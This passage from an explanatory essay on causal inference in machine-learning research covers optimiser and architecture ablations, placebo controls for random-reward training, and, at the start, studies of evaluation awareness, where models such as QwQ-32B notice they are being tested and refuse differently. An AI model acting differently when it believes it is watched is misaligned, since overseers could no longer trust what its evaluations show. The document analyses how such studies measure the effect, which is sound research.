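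Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shift raises the share of responses showing awareness by 40 percentage points and the refusal rate by 8 points. The ratio estimator gives an effect of 8/40 = 0.20, meaning that awareness raises the chance of refusal by 20 points. But the pattern that the researchers added may overlap with one that produces refusal directly. If 5 of the 8 points come through this other path, awareness accounts for only 3 points, and its true effect is 3/40 = 0.075. In general:

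estimated effect = true effect + (change in outcome through other paths ÷ change in treatment)

Here that is 0.075 + 5/40 = 0.20.

Feng and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier steering studies, and their own steering results give it some support. On the AgentHarm tasks, steering QwQ-32B away from awareness cut refusal from 31.0% to 23.1% and stated awareness from 14.0% to 11.0%. Dividing the fall in refusal by the fall in stated awareness gives 7.9/3.0, or about 2.6. That can't be the effect of stated awareness, because nothing can raise a probability by more than 1. Chance may explain part of the excess, since the fall in stated awareness was not statistically significant. Steering may also have reduced awareness that the model did not state, which the denominator doesn't include.

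### Separating the paths to refusal

To find out how much each path contributes, Feng and colleagues altered neurons in QwQ-32B linked to mentions of a test, which almost eliminated such mentions and also reduced refusal. They then repeated the alteration but preserved the part of the model's internal signal along a "refusal direction", a pattern that distinguishes requests the model refuses from requests it accepts. Any difference in refusal between the two altered versions must come from that part of the signal.

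They split the remaining fall by whether the unaltered model had mentioned a test in the same response. The table gives each path's share, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Neurons altered | Fall in refusal | Missing text about a test | Unstated awareness and other internal changes | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
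| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

The missing text accounts for only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusal, and possibly none of it, while the refusal component accounts for about half. With 10,000 neurons altered, refusal fell by 5.7 points and stated awareness fell from about 8% of responses to almost none. The ratio estimator would divide the first fall by the second, giving an effect of about 0.7. If only 4% of the fall in refusal came from the missing text, the effect of stating awareness is closer to 0.03. The intervals in the table would allow an effect of up to roughly 0.12, still far below the raw gap of 0.37 between responses that mentioned a test and those that did not.

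Altering thousands of neurons might reduce refusal simply by disrupting the model. As a control, Feng and colleagues altered the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. They compared the two alterations on 1,208 responses in which neither the unaltered model nor the model with the targeted alteration had mentioned a test. With 30,000 neurons, the targeted alteration cut refusal from 56.5% to 46.4%, while the random one cut it only to 54.5%. So general disruption explains little of the fall, and none of it came from removing text about a test, because these responses had no such text to remove.

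Whether the refusal component violates the exclusion restriction depends on how the treatment is defined. If the treatment is a written mention of a test, it clearly does. If the treatment is awareness in any form, the neurons may respond to signs of a test and then push the model towards refusal. The component would then be a mediator, and its share would be part of the effect of awareness. But training may instead have given the same neurons two unrelated functions, which would make the component a separate path. The decomposition can't distinguish these explanations. It also covers only one model, and a single refusal direction in each layer may not capture everything that leads to refusal.

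### Three different measurements

Part of the difficulty is that "awareness" can refer to several things that researchers measure separately. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared them in six open models. They measured internal awareness with a probe, a simple formula that scores how closely a model's activations resemble its activations during a test. Given one benchmark prompt and one ordinary prompt, the probe at each model's best layer picked out the benchmark prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

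Stated awareness was much rarer. Another language model scored the responses for awareness of a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored zero. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's score was never stronger than 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no stronger than when a random internal direction replaced the probe. So few responses stated awareness that a strong correlation would have been hard to detect, but a researcher still can't safely use one measure in place of the other.

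Steering tested causal influence, and the results differed again. Pushing activations towards the probe's test-like side raised the average judge score by as much as 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in Qwen3-8B, but by only about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The effect on Qwen3-32B was irregular, and some settings produced empty responses. These results concern the instrument's relevance, because they show that shifting activations can change what some models state about being tested. Heidari and colleagues did not measure refusal, so their results can't provide the numerator of the ratio.

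Feng and colleagues also used a probe. Before the model had begun to reason, altering 30,000 targeted neurons lowered the probe's score, but altering 30,000 random neurons as a control lowered it 54% as much. A lower score therefore does not always mean less awareness, so the 39 to 47% in the table is an upper limit on the contribution of unstated awareness.

A steered model may also be in a state that never occurs naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that steering had little effect when the shift was about as large as the natural difference between two tasks. Shifts that worked were 77 times the typical natural change in one model and 26 times in another. Those experiments did not concern evaluation awareness, but if the same is true of awareness, a steering experiment may measure the effect of an artificial state rather than the effect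 of the awareness that arises when a model reads a realistic test.

### Where better instruments might come from

There seems to be no convincing published study that uses an instrumental variable to explain benchmark scores. Researchers have used language models to look for instruments in other fields, as in *IV Co-Scientist* (2026), where several AI agents propose and criticise candidates. AI development produces some random variation that could serve as an instrument, but each source has problems.

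Randomised access to an AI tool works like the flu letter, since some people who get access won't use the tool and some who don't will find it elsewhere. The exclusion restriction fails if access comes with extra training or attention from managers.

Randomly assigned graders could also serve as an instrument. Suppose human graders decide which answers a developer adds to a model's fine-tuning data, and the developer wants to know whether adding an answer improves the model's later accuracy on that question. Comparing approved with rejected answers is misleading, because graders probably approve more answers to easy questions. But if software assigns answers to graders at random, some answers are more likely to be approved simply because they were assigned to a lenient grader. In an invented example, lenient graders approve 60% of answers and strict ones 40%, and the trained model later gets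 51% and 50% of the corresponding questions right. Dividing the 1-point difference in accuracy by the 20-point difference in approval gives an estimated effect of 5 percentage points for answers whose approval depended on the grader.

This design could fail in several ways. Lenient graders might also correct the answers they approve, which would violate the exclusion restriction. A grader who is lenient about facts might be strict about formatting and reject some answers that a "strict" colleague would accept, which would violate monotonicity. The method also assumes that training on one answer doesn't affect accuracy on other questions, but it did in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments.

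Random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, have an advantage as instruments because nothing about a model's quality influences them. But a seed that controls a whole training run can change the initial weights, the order of the data and much else, so it may affect the score by many paths. A seed that controls only which documents enter the training data is a better candidate, but it changes the mix of documents too little. If a developer draws a million documents at random from a collection in which 10% are code, the share of code will typically differ from 10% by only about 0.03 percentage points.

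An instrument that barely affects the treatment is called weak, and it can be worse than using no instrument. Calculating the estimate means dividing by that near-zero effect, so a little noise can make the result enormous or reverse its sign. In Angrist's data, draft eligibility raised the share of non-white men born in 1953 who served by less than 1 percentage point, and the estimated effect of service on annual earnings was −$5,928, with a standard error of $10,296.

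A weak instrument also magnifies small violations of the exclusion restriction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shift inside a model changes refusal by 1 point through a path other than awareness. The resulting error is 1/40 = 0.025 if the shift changes awareness by 40 points, but 1/2 = 0.5 if it changes awareness by only 2. Using many weak instruments together doesn't solve the problem. If a researcher treats every seed as a separate instrument and each training run has its own seed, the seeds predict each run's treatment perfectly, including the part that confounders caused. The method then produces the same estimate as an ordinary regression.

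## When does a controlled training experiment settle what caused a gain?

Machine-learning researchers can run controlled experiments, so they can often do without natural experiments and instrumental variables. The usual kind is an ablation, which compares a system with and without one component while holding everything else fixed. A good ablation can show whether the component helps in that training set-up. But holding everything else fixed is surprisingly hard, and the answer may be different for a larger model.

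### What an ablation has to hold fixed

Both versions should have the same size, training data and number of training tokens. The researcher should test them in the same way and put equal effort into finding good training settings for each.

A controlled experiment cannot always match two models on both parameter count and computation. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. One modified version, the Switch Transformer, had 1.1 billion parameters compared with the standard model's 223 million, but needed about the same amount of computation because it used only some of its parameters for each token. Giving the two models equal parameter counts would have made their computation unequal. Which one to match depends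 on whether memory or computation is the scarcer resource.

Even a perfectly matched pair of runs can mislead, because scores vary by chance. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model three times with different random seeds. Its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, a standard deviation of about 0.21 points. If each version has n runs, the standard error of the gap between their averages is:

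standard error = standard deviation × √(2 ÷ n)

With one run of each version, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.29 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 0.6 points one time in twenty. Three runs of each version reduce that threshold to about 0.3 points, but many proposed improvements are no larger than that.

### How often developers run one

Türkoğlu's November 2026 audit gives an idea of how often developers test their claims this way. It covers 40 reports on open-weight models, drawn at random from 64 eligible ones. Twelve reports did not present any part of the architecture or training method as new. The other 28 made 73 claims that some part was new. Of these claims, 19 (26%) had a controlled comparison, meaning one with the same model size, data and number of tokens. Another 20 had a comparison that changed other things as well,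 and 34 had no comparison.

Eleven of the 28 reports had a controlled comparison for at least one claim, and four had one for every claim. The LongCat-Flash report had none for any of its nine claims. The four reports that documented more than one training run all date from before 2024.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded each report separately, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. The first two often differed on what counted as a claim, with 51 claims appearing on both lists and 53 on only one. On the shared claims, they agreed moderately well about the type of comparison (Cohen's kappa was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Grok settled 33 of the final 73 claims, including 7 of the 19 with controlled comparisons. A program checked that every quotation appeared in the report, but no human has checked the coding.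 The 26% share of claims with controlled comparisons is therefore approximate, though the coders would need to have missed at least 18 for the true share to be a majority.

Türkoğlu points out that an untested claim may still be true. A comparison can also meet the audit's definition of "controlled" even if tuning was unequal, so some of these comparisons may not be fully controlled.

### How unequal tuning confounds an experiment

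Tuning matters most in comparisons of optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters after each batch of text. The usual choice is AdamW. Its settings, or hyperparameters, include the learning rate and the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. A researcher who has invented a new optimiser may spend weeks finding good settings for it and then run AdamW with settings from an old paper. If the new optimiser does better, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the method and how much from the tuning.

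Using identical settings for both doesn't solve the problem. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a variant of Muon, a newer optimiser, in which weight decay becomes weaker as training goes on. With the same settings for both versions, the variant's prediction error was lower by 0.0350 bits per byte of text. Ordinary Muon would have needed 1.52 times as much compute to match it. After Xin tuned the two versions separately, the gap was 0.0026 bits and the compute ratio was 1.03. In the terms of the formula for confounding:

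observed gap = 0.0026 (method) + 0.0324 (tuning) = 0.0350

The shared weight decay was too strong for both versions, but it hurt ordinary Muon more. The small remaining advantage is probably real, since the variant did better in all four pairs of repeated runs.

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, argued that the range of settings researchers search may be the most important factor behind published rankings of optimisers. Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, can closely approximate an older optimiser called momentum if one of its constants is very large, so a fully tuned Adam should never do worse than momentum. Adam had done worse in earlier experiments, but researchers had tuned only its learning rate and how that rate fell during training. When Choi and colleagues tuned its other settings too, Adam never did worse than momentum.

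### Eleven optimisers with equal tuning

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) applied the same lesson to language models. The inventors of newer optimisers had mostly claimed that their methods trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, and in one case 3 times. Several had compared their method with AdamW set to the learning rate OpenAI used for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters by changing only that learning rate. An optimiser no better than well-tuned AdamW could therefore have appeared to double the speed of training.

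They compared 11 optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and 20 to 160 training tokens per parameter. They tuned the settings in three stages:

1. For six combinations of model size and data, they started from settings close to those in each optimiser's original paper. They varied one setting at a time and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They went through the settings repeatedly until no change helped.
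2. They identified the settings whose best values depended on the amount of data or the size of the model, and retuned only those for six more combinations.
3. They fitted a formula to the best values from all 12 combinations and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. To check the formula, they also tuned AdamW fully at that size with 20 tokens per parameter. The loss with the predicted settings was within 0.003 of the best they found.

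They measured speed by data:

speed-up = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss ÷ tokens the other optimiser needs

No optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, treat each table of parameters as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. They were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the faster training brought no gain on benchmarks. After 193 billion tokens, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten tests and the one trained with Muon averaged 66.98%. The inventors of Soap, who had tuned AdamW separately, had claimed a 1.4-times speed-up, one of the most accurate of the earlier claims.

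Two other findings show how an ordinary comparison could go wrong. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them. The optimisers' rankings also changed during training as the learning rate fell, so a researcher who compared unfinished runs could misjudge which optimiser was best.

### Does the advantage last in larger models?

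These experiments measured the effect well for models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, but developers want to know the effect for much larger ones. This is a question of external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the setting, scale or population where researchers found it. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW.

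The downward trend might itself result from poor tuning. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned each optimiser thoroughly on a model with 190 million parameters, then used mathematical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for larger models. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a third optimiser, Shampoo, remained about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the settings unchanged as models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared.

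Small tuning errors matter this much because a lot of extra compute lowers the loss only slightly. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, an estimate that Qiu and colleagues cite, then:

percentage change in compute ≈ percentage change in loss ÷ 0.05

A 2% error in loss therefore looks like a 40% difference in compute, about the size of the whole disputed advantage.

A follow-up to the 2025 comparison suggests that weight decay may limit Muon's speed-up. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again found a speed-up of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. When they replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall magnitude of each table of parameters constant, the speed-up was 20 to 30%. The modified Muon also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but the researchers chose the settings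 for both by hand, so that result is less informative than those from the smaller experiments.

The same trade-off between scale and control appears in NVIDIA's much larger experiments. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model, with about 3 billion parameters active per token, on 3 trillion tokens. With the same batch size (the amount of text per training step), the Muon version scored 2.9 points higher than the AdamW version on maths and 0.5 points higher on common-sense reasoning, and the two were level on coding. At 72 billion parameters, Muon led by 4.5 points on coding but trailed by 3.3 on maths. In that comparison, the Muon run's batch size rose gradually to twice the AdamW run's, which stayed constant. Khona and colleagues also set the learning rates by matching the typical size of the two optimisers' updates instead of tuning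 the rate for each optimiser. Their results are good evidence that Muon works at this scale, but we can't tell from them precisely how much of the difference comes from the optimiser.

An effect can also reverse with scale. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. Larger models reach this point with fewer tokens per parameter. A developer who experimented only with small models and short runs could therefore choose the worse optimiser for a large model.

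The answer also depends on how success is measured. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon kept its advantage over AdamW per training step from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters in diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. But each Muon step took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

### Retesting changes to the Transformer

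Researchers have tested architectures less thoroughly at large scale, but two studies retested many published changes under common conditions. Narang and colleagues implemented the changes in one codebase and trained each version for 524,288 steps. They also trained each version five times for an eighth as long to measure random variation. Most of the changes did not help. The exceptions were mainly small changes, such as a different activation function (a simple formula applied inside each layer); changes that added parameters or computation; and changes invented in the same codebase.

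The last group suggests that a method may depend on details of the software its inventors developed it in. Errors in the new code could also have made other methods look bad. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

Unlike the optimiser researchers, Narang and colleagues kept the same settings for nearly every version, arguing that a really useful change should not need special tuning. As a check, they tried 25 configurations of one weak design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its original result, and the best reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182.

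Keeping the settings fixed shows what happens when a developer adds a component to an existing training recipe without adjusting anything else, while tuning each version separately compares the versions at their best. Fixed settings tend to favour the standard model, because developers have spent years finding settings that suit it.

Zhao and colleagues also used fixed settings when they tested 19 newer changes in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Their standard model already included SwiGLU, an activation function that had helped in the 2021 tests, so the changes had to improve on a stronger starting point. The table shows some of the differences in average benchmark accuracy from the standard model, in percentage points.

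| Change | 1.2 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Selective Attention | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm and Selective Attention | +0.23 | +1.18 |
| QK-Norm and GeGLU | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| Sigmoid Attention | −16.12 | −18.03 |

At the smaller size, six of the 19 changes appeared to beat the standard model by more than two standard deviations of its score. But if none of the 19 had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues counted only Softpick and HybridNorm as improvements.

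Even that may overstate the evidence, because they treated a standard deviation estimated from three runs as exact. A t-test that allows for this uncertainty gives HybridNorm's single run a p-value of about 0.11 before correction. Softpick has three runs of its own and a p-value of 0.0053, which becomes about 0.10 after correction for 19 tests. The evidence that some changes do serious harm is much stronger.

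HybridNorm failed at 3 billion parameters with all three random seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. A developer who had relied on the smaller experiment would have lost the larger run, although different settings might have prevented the failure. The seven promising changes that finished training at the larger size all still beat the standard model, but their ranking changed. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than seven independent successes because all seven were compared with the same single run of the standard model, and if that run was unlucky, every change would look better than it is.

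The table also suggests that components interact. At the smaller size, QK-Norm added 0.53 points to the standard model but lowered the score of a model that already had Selective Attention by 0.22 points (from +0.45 to +0.23). At the larger size, it added 1.39 points to the standard model and 0.11 to the Selective Attention model. With so few runs, chance may explain part of this. Still, two correct ablations of the same component can give different results if they start from different models. Developers who remove one part at a time from a finished system learn what each part contributes to that system, but they can't add those contributions to get the total gain.

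The experiment also has to measure the right outcome. Sigmoid Attention's loss was only 2.4% higher than the standard model's, but its benchmark accuracy was 16 points lower. A developer who measured only loss to save money on testing would have greatly underestimated how much worse the model was.

### When a small experiment is worth more than a large comparison

Controlled training experiments quickly become expensive as models grow. A run at 1.2 billion parameters took Zhao and colleagues about 16 hours on one machine with eight AI chips, while a run at 3 billion took about three days on two such machines. For the largest models, Türkoğlu notes, each extra run costs as much as the original training.

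Researchers therefore often have to choose between a controlled experiment on small models and a regression across large public ones. The experiment removes confounding, but its result may not apply to larger models. The regression covers models of the relevant size, but its estimate may be confounded. Suppose an ingredient adds 2 points to a small model and 1 point to a large one, but large models with the ingredient score 5 points higher than those without it, partly because their developers also prepare them better for the test. A well-run small experiment would overstate the ingredient's effect on large models by about 1 point, while the comparison of large models would overstate it by 4.

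Researchers can also look for a trend by repeating a small ablation at three or four model sizes, tuning both versions each time, and checking whether the effect shrinks as the models grow. Xin did this on a single graphics processor with models that had between 1.9 and 15 million active parameters. With both versions tuned, the advantage grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte as model size increased. But the two larger sizes had only one run per setting, and some of the best settings lay outside the range Xin tested. Xin also tried predicting the largest model's best settings from the two smaller ones. Errors in those predictions worsened the results by 0.0014 to 0.0020 bits per byte, a large part of the advantage, so even a carefully measured trend may be a poor guide to models thousands of times larger.

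A small experiment is of little use when small models can't do the task at all. For example, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that some small older models were guessing on MMLU. An ablation on those models would have shown that almost nothing affected the score. Researchers can sometimes fix this with a more sensitive measure or by fine-tuning both versions of the model on the task first. Otherwise they need larger models.

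For some questions, researchers can't run the full experiment and must rely on observational evidence. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without its data and code, and nobody can rerun several years of the industry's development to find out how much of its progress came from better algorithms. Experiments can still check part of an observational estimate, as they did when Whitfill questioned Ho and colleagues' figure for algorithmic progress.

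## What can a placebo reveal about a training method?

A controlled experiment can show that a training method raises scores, but the gain may not come from the part of the method that its inventors thought was responsible. For example, a new kind of training might help only because it gives the model more practice with the test's format. Medical researchers face the same problem, so they compare a drug with a placebo, a pill without the active ingredient. A placebo is one kind of negative control, a test in which the supposed cause cannot operate, so any effect that still appears must come from something else.

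### A vaccine that seemed to work too early

Observational studies of older people suggested that influenza vaccination cut deaths by about half. According to a systematic review, *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, this was implausible because influenza caused less than 10% of deaths in that age group. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) tested the finding with eight years of data on 72,527 people aged 65 or over. The table gives risks for vaccinated people relative to unvaccinated people, so 0.39 means a 61% lower risk.

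| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital admission for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before the influenza season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During the season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After the season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Vaccinated people had the largest advantage before the season, when the vaccine had almost nothing to protect them from, probably because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. Adjusting for diagnoses in the medical records moved the estimates even further from 1 instead of removing the bias.

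The early figure is probably too large a correction, because 0.56 ÷ 0.39 is about 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine raised the risk of death during the season by 44%. More plausibly, the bias faded with time, perhaps because many of the people who were too ill to get vaccinated died early. If it faded at a steady rate, bias alone would give a relative risk of about 0.54 during the season, close to the observed 0.56. This rough calculation shows no benefit from the vaccine, but it can't exclude a small one.

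*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid test. The supposed cause must have no effect on the outcome, and the test must share the biases of the original comparison. Deaths before the influenza season meet both conditions, because the vaccine can't prevent them but frailty can cause them. Lottery wins would meet only the first, because vaccinated people would presumably win as often as anyone else even if their health differed.

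A negative control outcome is one that the real treatment can't affect, such as deaths before the season or the 1975 earnings that Imbens and Xu used to check the job-training estimates. A sugar pill is a negative control exposure, meaning a treatment that can't work, tested on the real outcome.

A negative control fails when an effect appears where there should be none. The main estimate is then probably biased too, but the treatment may still work. For example, a randomised trial described in *Influenza vaccination in the elderly* found that the vaccine did prevent influenza in older people. The bias may also not be confounding. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, notes that measurement error or selection can produce the same result. Passing the test does not prove that the estimate is unbiased either, because two biases in opposite directions can cancel out.

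Researchers can also use a negative control to check whether an adjustment works. The medical news outlet MDedge reported on a 2008 study in which vaccinated people appeared to have a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before the influenza season. After the researchers controlled for frailty and illness, that false benefit almost disappeared, which made their estimate for the season itself more credible.

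### Training a model on random rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question with a known solution, and a program rewards the correct ones. The popular algorithm GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

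In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse ones and kept the rest of the training the same. In the most extreme version, they rewarded answers at random. A right answer had the same chance of a positive advantage as a wrong one, so the rewards contained no information about mathematics. The random reward can be interpreted as a placebo, although Shao and colleagues call it a spurious reward. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

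| Which answers got a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Answers with a result in the requested format | 13.8 |

Correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, which is an estimate of what the information in the rewards added for this model and benchmark. Someone who had invented the majority-vote reward and tested it without a placebo could easily have credited it with the whole 27.1-point gain.

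When no answer got a reward, accuracy stayed the same, as expected, because GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. But random rewards eventually raised accuracy by roughly 15 to 20 points, whether 70% of answers were rewarded or only 0.1%.

With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues also retested two published training methods, one based on majority votes and the other on a single training question. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on other model families.

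Part of Qwen's gain came from a low starting score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's official chat template made the base model much worse at MATH-500, and that much of the apparent gain only returned it to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a better prompt, which requires no training. But poor prompting doesn't explain why random rewards would correct the problem, or why they did so mainly in Qwen.

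### Does training amplify existing habits?

Shao and colleagues think that training on random rewards strengthens behaviors the model already has. Before the training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model couldn't run it and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training on random rewards, more than 90% of its answers contained code. On average across the rewards tested, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

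That pattern is only a correlation, so they also changed the habit directly. Making the model begin each answer by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. Code can't explain all of the gains from training, because when they rewarded a chosen wrong answer only if it contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before.

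Random rewards might strengthen a habit because of clipping, a GRPO rule that limits how far each round of updates can change a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its increase, whereas a token with a probability of 0.5 has an upper limit of 0.6. Random increases and decreases would otherwise cancel out on average, but clipping favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

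The evidence that clipping explains the gains from random rewards is mixed. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, though accuracy rose in some runs. The revised version of their paper, from February 2026, still presents clipping as the explanation. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, which affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. This calculation is less decisive than the experiment because, under random rewards, the ordinary updates point in random directions and largely cancel out, while a small correction in a constant direction can add up.

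### Had the model memorised the benchmark?

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%, without seeing the full question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

A model might complete a problem it hasn't seen because competition problems are predictable, so Wu and colleagues repeated the test on a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5. Qwen completed none of these problems exactly and got 2% of the answers right. This comparison can be interpreted as a negative control for memorisation and is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data.

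It is harder to show that this contamination caused the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on some of them. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, while random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains. But the new problems were long strings of numbers and operations, while most MATH-500 problems are written in words and need different methods. The two sets therefore differ in the kind of problem as well as in whether the model may have seen them before. A habit such as writing code might help with one kind and not the other, even if neither set had leaked into the training data.

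The AIME, an American mathematics competition, allows a closer comparison because its format changes little from year to year. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models' training data, rewards other than correct ones changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This supports contamination as an explanation, but each test has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

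Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside Qwen2.5. After training on spurious rewards, the model became better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the text of the questions. They traced this to a group of middle layers that appears to trigger the recall of memorised solutions. Their work offers a plausible mechanism by which contamination could produce the gain, but it is less informative about how much of the gain would remain if the model had memorised nothing.

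### Do random rewards help stronger models?

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to models that are already good at the task. Suppose a model writes G answers to a question and n of them are correct. With correct rewards, the total push towards the correct answers, before dividing by the standard deviation, is:

n × (G − n) ÷ G

With 16 answers, the push towards correct answers is 4 if 8 are correct and only 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards reduce the average push to zero, so a model that usually answers correctly loses less of it. This may explain why strong models don't get much worse. It doesn't explain why they improve, because with random rewards the average push is zero for every model.

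The experiments also show gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math models. A Llama model previously trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable. The smaller, weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way.

Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination can't account for the gains. The Llama result supports this only weakly, because they report contamination on MATH-500 in both the base model and the model it learned from. The result for the small Qwen model is better evidence that contamination alone is not enough, but the studies disagree about it. Shao and colleagues found that the same model did improve under random rewards, only more slowly.

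### Identical answers, different learners

If good answers explain the gains, two models trained on the same answers and rewards should improve by similar amounts. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using two saved copies, or checkpoints, of OLMo-2 7B. The earlier one came from the end of main pretraining, and the later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a curated mixture that included task-focused data. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set with identical random rewards, running each combination 16 times. The table gives their accuracy on newly generated school-level maths problems.

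| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Accuracy after the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each set, both learners had the same number of rewarded wrong answers. The later checkpoint's advantage therefore can't come from writing better answers, though Chen and colleagues' explanation requires that it does. Something about the learner itself must matter too. Better answers may still help, since both checkpoints gained more from the later checkpoint's answers.

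The table's results are more convincing for the later checkpoint's own answers than for the earlier checkpoint's answers. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, one run of the later checkpoint gained 66.5 points, and the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Without that run, the later checkpoint would have no advantage. With the later checkpoint's own answers, the other 15 runs gained nearly 12 points on average, so that comparison doesn't depend on a single lucky run.

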